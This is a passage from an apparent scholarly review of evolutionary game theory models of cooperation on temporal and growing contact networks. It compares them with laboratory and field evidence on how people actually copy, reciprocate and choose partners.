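with M and R as before. Zhao and colleagues call R the reciprocity intensity, but it has the same definition as the return probability in the work of Meng and colleagues, so both ways of splitting the record lead to the same quantity. As a check, take 100 people with six neighbours each, who play with and copy the same people. Treating all pairs alike, M is N − 1 = 99, and R is 1/6, because someone who follows a link has one chance in six of coming back. The threshold is 98 / (100/6 − 2) = 98 / 14.67 = 6.68, the same as from the formula for regular networks.

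If everybody has d partners to play with but people differ in how many they can copy, R comes to

R = (1/2d) × (1 + average of k_i/k_j)

where k is the number of people someone can copy, and the average runs over every learning link in both directions. A link between two people with three role models each contributes 1 and 1. A link between someone with one role model and someone with four contributes 1/4 and 4, for an average of about 2.1. A number and its reciprocal always average at least 1, so any inequality between linked people raises R, and the overall number of role models drops out.

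Someone with a single role model copies that person whenever they reconsider, and in this model the role model is always also a partner. If the partner helps, the person helped soon becomes a helper too. The well-informed person at the other end of the link is a role model for many. A benefit that passes between these two is therefore especially likely to be returned.

Inequality also concentrates copying on a few well-connected people, so the walks meet sooner, M is smaller and the threshold rises. When the two networks are the same, R stays at 1 divided by the average degree, however unequal the degrees, so only this harmful effect remains and inequality usually hinders cooperation. Suppose a group of 100 has an average of six neighbours, and the mean squared degree is 1.5 times the square of the mean. If this applies to both networks, the approximation for heterogeneous networks from the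 section on static contacts gives a threshold of about 7.1 instead of 6.68. If everyone plays with exactly six partners and only the learning network is this unequal, R rises to about 0.21, M falls to about 66, and the threshold is about 5.4. This assumes that the number of role models a person has is unrelated to the number that the people they copy have.

Inequality of this kind arises by chance whenever a network gets sparser. If each of eight links is active with probability 3/4, the mean of the squared number of active links is 1.04 times the square of the mean. With probability 1/4, the ratio is 1.38. The effect doesn't require hubs, departments or busy lunch hours, which is presumably why shuffling the time stamps left the pattern intact.

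Zhao and colleagues also designed learning networks with an algorithm that gives some people a larger chance of receiving links. The threshold was lowest when people with few partners had the most role models, and highest when the extra links went to those who already had many partners. As in the work of Meng and colleagues, the order of the snapshots mattered. Placing snapshots with high R first gave the lowest thresholds, in some cases almost half the static value, and placing them last gave the highest. Because these sequences include artificial snapshots on the office and village networks, they show possible ways of organizing information but are weak evidence of how it reached people in those places.

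### Networks that grow

Real groups also change because people arrive. *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* (Sheng, Li and Wang, 2023) models populations that only grow. Each starts as a small group containing one cooperator, and newcomers, all defectors, join in steps until the network is complete. People play with and copy the same neighbours, so the model does not separate those two networks. It does isolate one kind of changing contact, in which new people arrive but the links between those already present stay the same.

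They compare the cooperator's chance of taking over with its chance in the complete static network of N people, which is 1/N when payoffs have no effect. Suppose that m people with an average of k₁ neighbours settle on one strategy before Δm newcomers arrive with ΔK links, all to existing members. The cooperator first has to take over the original group, with probability 1/m. It then has to take over the larger one, and the probability of this is the original members' share of all link ends, because a person's chance of being the ancestor of everyone is proportional to their number of neighbours. Growth is therefore better for the cooperator if

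(1/m) × (mk₁ + ΔK) / (mk₁ + 2ΔK) > 1/(m + Δm)

This holds whenever the group at least doubles in one step. It also holds for smaller steps if the newcomers have few enough links, specifically if ΔK/Δm < mk₁/(m − Δm). For example, if six people with two neighbours each admit one newcomer with two links, the left side is 1/6 × 14/16 = 0.146 and the right side is 1/7 = 0.143. If the newcomer has three links, the left side falls to 0.139 and growth no longer helps.

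This condition does not depend on the game. The same inequality would favour a defector who starts in a small group of cooperators if all newcomers cooperated. The advantage comes from being a founder, and the model assumes that the founder cooperates. In one of their simulations, on scale-free networks of 100 people with payoffs switched off and only one round per snapshot, the cooperator took over in 3.1% of runs instead of 1%. The earliest members of such a network end up with many more links than average, which probably accounts for much of the advantage.

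This also explains how, on the same type of graph, growth can be good for cooperators in the work of Sheng and colleagues and the worst possible order in that of Meng and colleagues. In Sheng and colleagues' work, the founder's advantage exists before any benefits come in. In Meng and colleagues' work, everyone is present and can copy each other from the beginning, and the result concerns how large the benefit has to be.

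Sheng and colleagues applied the model to four badge recordings: the conference in Nice, the Science Gallery in Dublin, and an office building in 2013 and 2015. In all four, the growing version gave the cooperator a higher chance of taking over than the static one, and the chance rose with the number of rounds per snapshot. In the first version of the paper, Sheng, Li and Wang (2021) give approximate critical ratios for two of the recordings. At the conference, the ratio was 70.4 for the static network and 53.8 for the growing one. In the office in 2013, the ratios were −102.9 and −76.6, so neither version favours cooperation at any ratio, although the founder's advantage raised the cooperator's chance of success when the network grew.

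The conference value looks right. The formula for regular networks gives 62 for about 400 people with 47.5 partners each, and moderate variation in the number of partners would account for the difference. The office value is harder to believe as a description of face-to-face contacts. Meng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both obtained positive thresholds for the office, and the formula for regular networks also gives a positive threshold for an average of 15 partners. For the threshold to be that negative at this density, the standard deviation of the number of partners would have to be around one and a half times the mean. It seems more likely that Sheng and colleagues built a much denser network from the data, though it is not clear how.

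Their growing networks also keep no timing information except the order in which people arrive. Two people are linked once both have arrived, even if they first met on the last day. Nobody leaves the network, which is tolerable for a conference, where most participants stay until the end, but wrong for the gallery, where visits are short.

### Which split suits face-to-face contact

When two people talk, each can help the other and see how the other behaves. The most literal reading of a badge record is therefore that playing and copying happen on the same changing network, as in the simulations of Li and colleagues. Any argument for separating them has to rely on memory or on contact outside the recording, and the two ways of separating them require different assumptions about these.

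Zhao and colleagues assume that people keep exchanging benefits with everyone they met, including those who are absent, but forget how a partner was doing as soon as the window closes. This could describe an office where colleagues depend on each other's work all week but see only a few of them each day. But those interactions run through shared projects and e-mail, which the badges don't record, so a list of who works with whom would be a better interaction network than a list of who stood face to face. People who remember what they saw yesterday would also be closer to the static baseline.

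Meng and colleagues assume that people help those they are with and remember how everyone they know is doing. This seems more natural for workplaces and schools, where most people knew each other before the recording began, than for conferences. Because the learning network includes every pair in the recording, on the first morning of a conference a participant can copy someone they will not meet until the last afternoon. A learning network that contained only the people met so far would avoid this, but none of these studies uses one.

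Simulations with other ranges of play and copying suggest that the choice affects the results. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, players of a public goods game played only with their immediate neighbours but could copy people further away. As the copying range grew, cooperation first declined, then recovered or at least stopped declining. When players also played with people further away, cooperation did not spread at all. Meng and colleagues' arrangement roughly corresponds to narrow play with wide copying, and Zhao and colleagues' to wide play with narrow copying, although distance in a simulated network is a crude substitute for a window of time.

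Based on the reordered recordings, Meng and colleagues suggest that offices could schedule team meetings, and hospitals consultations, so that people with few contacts interact first. A planner would need to know in advance how many people everyone will meet. Rescheduling a meeting would also change when the participants observe each other, whereas in the model the learning network stays the same whatever the schedule. If the timing of copying changed along with the timing of play, the benefit of this ordering might be smaller or absent.

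The unsorted results are the relevant ones for contacts as they occurred. Cooperation did no better or worse under the recorded order than under random orders of the same snapshots, and the effect of temporary information remained when the time stamps were permuted. When the networks for playing and copying are separate, the recordings seem to matter through how many partners people have and how unequal those numbers are, and hardly through when people meet.

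## Whether people copy others as the models assume

Every contact study has to supply its own update rule, and these rules assume that people notice how well others are doing and tend to copy the successful ones. Researchers can test this assumption by paying people to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on an artificial network and logging every choice. The experiments below test the copying step, but none of them used a recorded contact network.

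### How students switched

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. In 15 groups, each student kept the same four neighbours on a small grid for 25 rounds. In the other ten, everyone's position changed at random each round. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. This is a donation game with a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 30, plus a bonus of 10 cents per game for each player.

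About 70% of students cooperated at the start, whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. Cooperation then declined in both treatments, with no significant difference between them, and stable clusters of cooperators never formed.

At first, 62% of choices agreed with the rule of copying the best earner in the neighbourhood, which is a weak result because random choices between two options would agree half the time. In the model Traulsen and colleagues fitted, 76% of the earliest decisions are random and the rest copy the best earner. The random share falls by about 4% per round, to roughly 30% by the end. Some of that fall may only reflect students who kept defecting among other defectors, since repeating what everyone nearby does also counts as copying.

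The students often switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using, which theorists call exploration. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, though the second figure comes from only 45 cases. At the 28% rate, ten cooperators with only each other as neighbours would all cooperate in the next round about 4% of the time. Most simulations on contact records include little or no exploration.

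Payoffs did affect copying. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule and estimated a selection strength of 1.2 per euro. If payoffs are averaged over the four neighbours and measured in units of the cost, this is about 0.48, nearly fifty times the value of 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues used for the sensor recordings. Fits that treat exploration separately give 0.27 for cooperators and 0.40 for defectors. Selection among the students was therefore too strong for the weak-selection formulas to be reliable, but far weaker than in simulations where players almost always copy a richer neighbour.

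Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed these data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. They found that students changed strategy in the same way whether or not their neighbours were fixed, and differently from how the most popular models in which networks promote cooperation assume.

### Hubs that made no difference

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the largest test of the prediction that hubs greatly help cooperation, in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, and placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The students played 51 rounds of the weak prisoner's dilemma with b of about 1.43.

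Cooperation fell from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds, then slowly to about 30%. The two curves were nearly identical, and people with many neighbours cooperated about as much as people with few. In a second phase of 59 rounds, with neighbours reshuffled every round, cooperation was low from the start. The same students played both phases in the same order, so they may have carried their pessimism into the second.

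The hub result is limited because the screen showed payoffs normalised for the number of neighbours, to prevent players from guessing how many neighbours others had. In simulations, the advantage of hubs comes mostly from their total earnings, which the students could not see even if they wanted to copy the richest neighbour. The experiment therefore shows only that hubs do not help when people see payoffs per contact, which is arguably what they see in an office.

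This may not matter, though, because the students seem to have ignored the payoffs they did see. A student's next choice could be predicted from how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round and whether the student had cooperated too, but not from the largest payoff gap in the neighbourhood. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) first described it in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, which reports a lattice experiment.

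Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, turned this pattern into an update rule. If a share x of a player's neighbours cooperated in the last round, the player now cooperates with probability

- 0.345 + 0.64x after cooperating
- 0.224 − 0.072x after defecting

When half the neighbours cooperate, a player in a cooperative mood has a 67% probability of cooperating, compared with 19% for a player in a defecting mood. Players respond strongly to their neighbours when in a cooperative mood but hardly respond when in a defecting one.

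In their simulated population, 36% of players follow this rule. Another 59% mostly defect, cooperating a third of the time whatever happens, and 5% mostly cooperate, defecting a third of the time. If c is the overall share of cooperation and P is the chance that a moody player cooperates, then in the long run

P = (0.224 − 0.072c) / (0.879 − 0.712c)

c = 0.231 + 0.361P

The solution is c = 0.34, close to the level of cooperation among the Aragón students. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, so simulations with 10,000 players gave the same level of cooperation on a lattice, a random graph, a scale-free network and in a well-mixed population. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) extended the result in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*. They simulated many update rules and found that networks made no difference under any rule that ignored neighbours'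 payoffs.

If people in offices and schools behave this way, most of what the contact studies found about windows, bursts and snapshots would not apply to them. But the rule can't predict how people would respond to a different game, because payoffs affect it only through the fitted numbers, which come from games with modest benefits.

### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that earlier experiments had failed because the theory did not predict cooperation in them. They arranged people on a ring with k neighbours each and tested the rule b/c > k.

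In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round. In the second, 1,163 online workers played 15 rounds with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours and ratios of 2, 4 or 6. When the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation stabilised, cooperators clustered, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. In the other combinations, cooperation kept declining and cooperators did not cluster.

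For games that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues use an equivalent ratio. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a defector against a cooperator and S for that cooperator, the ratio is

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

The Aragón game has an equivalent ratio of 17/3, or about 5.7. That is more than the four neighbours each player has on the lattice, so the experiment is evidence against the rule. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment had only one group per network and that teenagers may have experimented more.

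A later experiment also seems to contradict the rule. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), Grujić and Lenaerts had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16 on a grid. The ratio was 5 and everyone had four neighbours, so Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45% to 60% cooperation. Cooperation fell to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned more than cooperators.

However, the simple rule holds only for large populations. For 16 people with four neighbours each, the exact formula for regular networks gives a threshold of 7, so a ratio of 5 is too low. The table applies the formula to the main experiments.

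| Experiment | Group size | Neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Exact threshold | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | declined |
| Rand and colleagues, online, ratio above k | about 24 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 or 5.5 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online, ratio at or below k | about 24 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2.2, 5.5 or 11 | declined |
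| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | declined |

Of these experiments, only the Aragón lattice contradicts the theory. The thresholds assume weak selection and no exploration, so the agreement is partly luck, but the theory has done better than the number of failed experiments suggests. The results also fit when exploration is allowed for. In the online experiment, cooperators among cooperators explored by defecting 14.1% of the time when the benefit-to-cost ratio was too low, but only 5.1% of the time when it was high enough. Rand and colleagues calculate that 5.1% exploration raises the threshold to 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, still below the ratios at which cooperation succeeded.

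*Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) likewise treats exploration as reasoned behaviour rather than random noise. If that is right, simulations with a fixed exploration rate would not capture people's tendency to experiment less where cooperation is succeeding.

Cooperation can appear where the theory predicts even if people do not copy successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c > k, one cooperating neighbour is enough for a cooperator to break even. People who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would therefore produce much the same pattern without copying anybody.

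Grujić and Lenaerts tested copying more directly by showing neighbours' earnings to 80 of the participants and hiding them from the other 64. Overall cooperation did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the participants who saw earnings were more likely to switch when a neighbour was further ahead, and in a regression on individual choices their odds of cooperating were about 28% lower. The regression treats each person's 50 choices as independent, so it overstates the certainty. Still, this is reasonable evidence of some payoff copying, which works against cooperation where defectors earn more.

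### The case for simple rules

Theorists know that people are more complicated than their models. Traulsen and colleagues explain that most theorists keep strategies simple to separate the effects of population structure from those of the game. Wang and Su point out that simulations can include almost any mechanism but make it hard to identify the principle behind a result. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* warns theorists to be careful about what they conclude from behavioural experiments, since much of the theory concerns cases where new strategies appear rarely.

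This is a good defence of asking how a network could affect cooperation. If Li and colleagues run the same rule on a static and a changing network, any difference must come from the networks. But the result holds only for that rule, and the difference may vanish under a rule that ignores payoffs. The defence is therefore weaker for claims about how contact patterns affect the people who wore the sensors. It is stronger for microbes, where payoffs determine reproduction, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to humans.

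### Changing partners and choosing them

In the contact studies, the network changes regardless of what the players do. The closest counterpart in experiments with people is the control treatment in which neighbours change at random every round. Traulsen and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between this treatment and fixed neighbours, while Rand and colleagues found that it destroyed cooperation that fixed neighbours would have sustained.

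These treatments match only the fastest case in the simulations, with one decision per snapshot and an unchanged number of neighbours. Li and colleagues found gains when players made many decisions on each sparse snapshot. An experiment could test this by keeping a sparse network for ten rounds and then replacing it, but none of these experiments did.

Results differ when people choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could update their links frequently but fell when they could do so only rarely. People dropped defectors and linked to cooperators.

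Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave people more control over their links. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and players could cut links on their own or propose new ones, which formed only if the other person accepted. One update every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly. With updates every one or three rounds, 80% to 100% cooperated for most of the game.

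Two details of that experiment fit badly with copying models. When people could make several updates per round, the network was almost complete by round 4. In those models, selection never favours cooperation on a complete network, yet nearly everyone cooperated. Cooperation then collapsed just before the known end of the game. A player who copies whoever did well in the last round has no reason to anticipate the end, but a player protecting a reputation does, and everyone could see the recent choices of all 24 players.

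Cooperators rarely punished defectors by cutting links, and deletions made up 10% of updates. A cooperator gained four points from each cooperating partner and lost only one to each defecting partner, so adding links earned more than cutting them. When the researchers raised the loss from a defector to five points and made players lose points for mutual defection, cooperators did cut links, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

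Findings differ on how quickly people should be able to change their ties if cooperation is to last. Wang, Suri and Watts found that faster updating always helped, with diminishing returns. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, with 1,529 participants in 90 networks, reports that an intermediate speed was best. When ties changed slowly, people kept many of them, including ties to defectors. When ties changed too fast, defectors formed new ties faster than cooperators could cut them off. Neither pattern transfers to sensor data, which don't show whether a contact ended because of how someone behaved.

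The freedom to choose partners also changes what people copy. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours when ties were relatively fixed. When ties were more fluid, only selfishness spread, and people switched to cooperation fairly often regardless of what their neighbours did.

However, mobility alone had no noticeable effect on cooperation in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), where people played on a grid with empty sites they could move to. Clusters of cooperators formed briefly but dissolved within a few rounds, as cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating being cheated.

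*Limitation of time promotes cooperation in structured collaboration systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats contacts as games that take up time. Its model predicts more cooperation when everyone's collaboration time is equally limited, and experiments with over 1,400 people confirmed this. Contact time is very unequal in the badge recordings, so this benefit may not extend to them.

*Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) uses a game for six people, recruited online in November 2024. They start with five random links among them, an average of 1.7 neighbours each. Cooperating costs 50 units per neighbour and gives each neighbour 100, and some participants can change their links between rounds. Because data of this kind include both choices and links, researchers can use them to estimate an update rule instead of assuming one.

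### Meeting the same person again

In the copying models, a player treats all neighbours alike and remembers nothing about any of them. Colleagues who meet every day can do better. Suppose two people play the donation game and after each meeting will meet again with probability w. If both start by cooperating and then repeat the other's last move, they expect 1/(1 − w) meetings and each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Someone who always defects against such a partner earns b once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is therefore better if

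b/c > 1/w

The benefit-to-cost ratio needs to be only just above 1.05 for office colleagues with w = 0.95, but above 20 for a passing encounter with w = 0.05. The formula for death-birth copying ignores how often people meet, so it gives about 21 for everybody in the office.

*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that reciprocity of this kind, made possible by fixed neighbours, could explain the cooperation in network experiments. Rand and colleagues' results partly counter this, because people in their unsuccessful treatments also met the same neighbours every round and cooperation still declined. But each player had to choose one action for all neighbours, so withholding help from a defector also punished cooperating neighbours. This punishment becomes less targeted as the number of neighbours, k, grows, so reciprocity would also predict less cooperation at higher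 k. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

Strict reciprocity does not describe play on networks well either. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that simulated players who return their neighbours' behaviour end up all cooperating or all defecting within a few rounds, whereas real groups stay mixed.

Unequal contact may make reciprocity easier, because people have fewer histories to remember. Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018), in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, simulated repeated games in which players sometimes forget what a partner did. Cooperation was higher and forgetting did less damage when players met a few partners most of the time. Contacts in badge recordings are skewed in this way, so a model with memory might predict more cooperation on them than models run on unweighted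 snapshots do.

Information about third parties is less clearly useful. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated two-person games in groups of six. Telling them the outcomes of all the games in their group did not raise cooperation compared with telling them only their own. Reputation may matter mainly when people can act on it by changing partners, as they could in the experiment by Wang, Suri and Watts. Simulations are beginning to include both reputation and partner choice. In *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026), simulated players choose partners and remember how each one behaved. Their personality traits determine how many partners they want and how willing they are to cooperate.

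### Giving outside the laboratory

Anthropologists have data on giving, which contact sensors do not record. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers*, measured both social ties and giving among the Hadza of Tanzania. They found that people who gave more tended to have ties to others who gave more. *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping* summarises the Hadza networks as similar to modern ones in basic features such as mutual ties, ties between friends of friends and fewer ties over longer distances.

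The copying models predict such clusters of givers, but the clusters might also form because people seek out others like themselves or because camps differ in how much everyone shares. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues (2016) found in *Competition for Cooperation* that giving also varied between individuals in gift games among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa.

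The most relevant field result for changing networks comes from the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016), Smith, Dyble and colleagues recorded transfers of resources and ran two games in several camps. Camps with more stable membership had more reciprocal sharing. This suggests that turnover reduces cooperation by weakening reciprocity, a mechanism missing from the simulations on sensor data. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people may also stay longer in camps where sharing works.

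Over longer periods, giving changes the network. *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* (von Rueden, Redhead et al., 2019) followed men's cooperation ties for eight years. Kinship, reciprocity and shared partners strongly predicted whom a man named as a partner. Men of higher status gained more partners, and men also gained status by cooperating with higher-status men.
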